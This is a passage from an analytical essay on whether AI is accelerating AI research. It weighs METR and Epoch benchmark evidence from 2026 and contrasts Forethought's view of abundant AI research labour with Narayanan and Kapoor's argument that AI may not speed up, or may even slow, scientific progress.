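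METR also guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI, while other causes probably contributed at the start. If so, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically fast" since about that summer.

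Epoch's index shows a similar acceleration across companies. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of that trend. This was five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff on any of the real tasks it tried, so a jump in the index may exaggerate the gain in useful ability.

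These figures count against any forecast that current methods would have levelled off by now. They are weaker evidence that *r* is above 1. The index could be rising because of reasoning training that still has room to grow, other new methods, or AI's help with research, and the estimate of AI's contribution rests on a guess. The speed-up of 1.7 times also came while companies were adding chips and staff, whereas *r* describes progress when neither grows. The November figures may not be final, given the same forecasters' record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026.

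### Whether cheap research effort is enough

Optimists accept that ideas are getting harder to find but expect AI to make research effort abundant soon. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected the number to reach millions within a few years. Such an increase in effort would outweigh most historical declines in research productivity. If productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, as Bloom and his co-authors found for chip-making, a tenfold increase in effort would make up for 34 years of decline. Even if the first AI researchers needed a great deal of computing power for every useful thought, Forethought expects better software to reduce that requirement quickly. On this view it hardly matters whether a paradigm is running out, because researchers would reach the end of it sooner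 and have labour left over to search for the next.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, question whether AI will speed up scientific progress in their 2025 essay *Could AI Slow Science?* They note that research effort has grown while progress has stayed flat. If the bottleneck is something other than the volume of research, using AI to produce more of it is like adding lanes to a motorway when the queue is at the toll booth.

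They also think that AI could make matters worse. Astronomers who used Ptolemy's system improved their predictions by adding circles. With AI, they could have made those predictions much better, and would have had even less reason to switch to Copernicus's system. Scientists who can get good predictions without understanding a subject may also stop trying to understand it.

The evidence for this argument has the weaknesses of citation counts and growth figures, and the example of the astronomers is a thought experiment. The argument also applies better to some fields than others. AI software favours the optimists, because a better training method produces a better score within days, and nobody has to understand why it works. Judging a new theory of disease takes far longer and depends much more on people.

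Both cases depend on the share of research that AI cannot do. If AI does 80 per cent of the work instantly, and people spend all their time on the rest, research goes at most five times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. At 99 per cent, the limit is a hundred times. Forethought assumes that the remaining share falls to zero. If the remaining work is choosing new questions, *r* still measures how fast people and AI together can use up the questions they already have.
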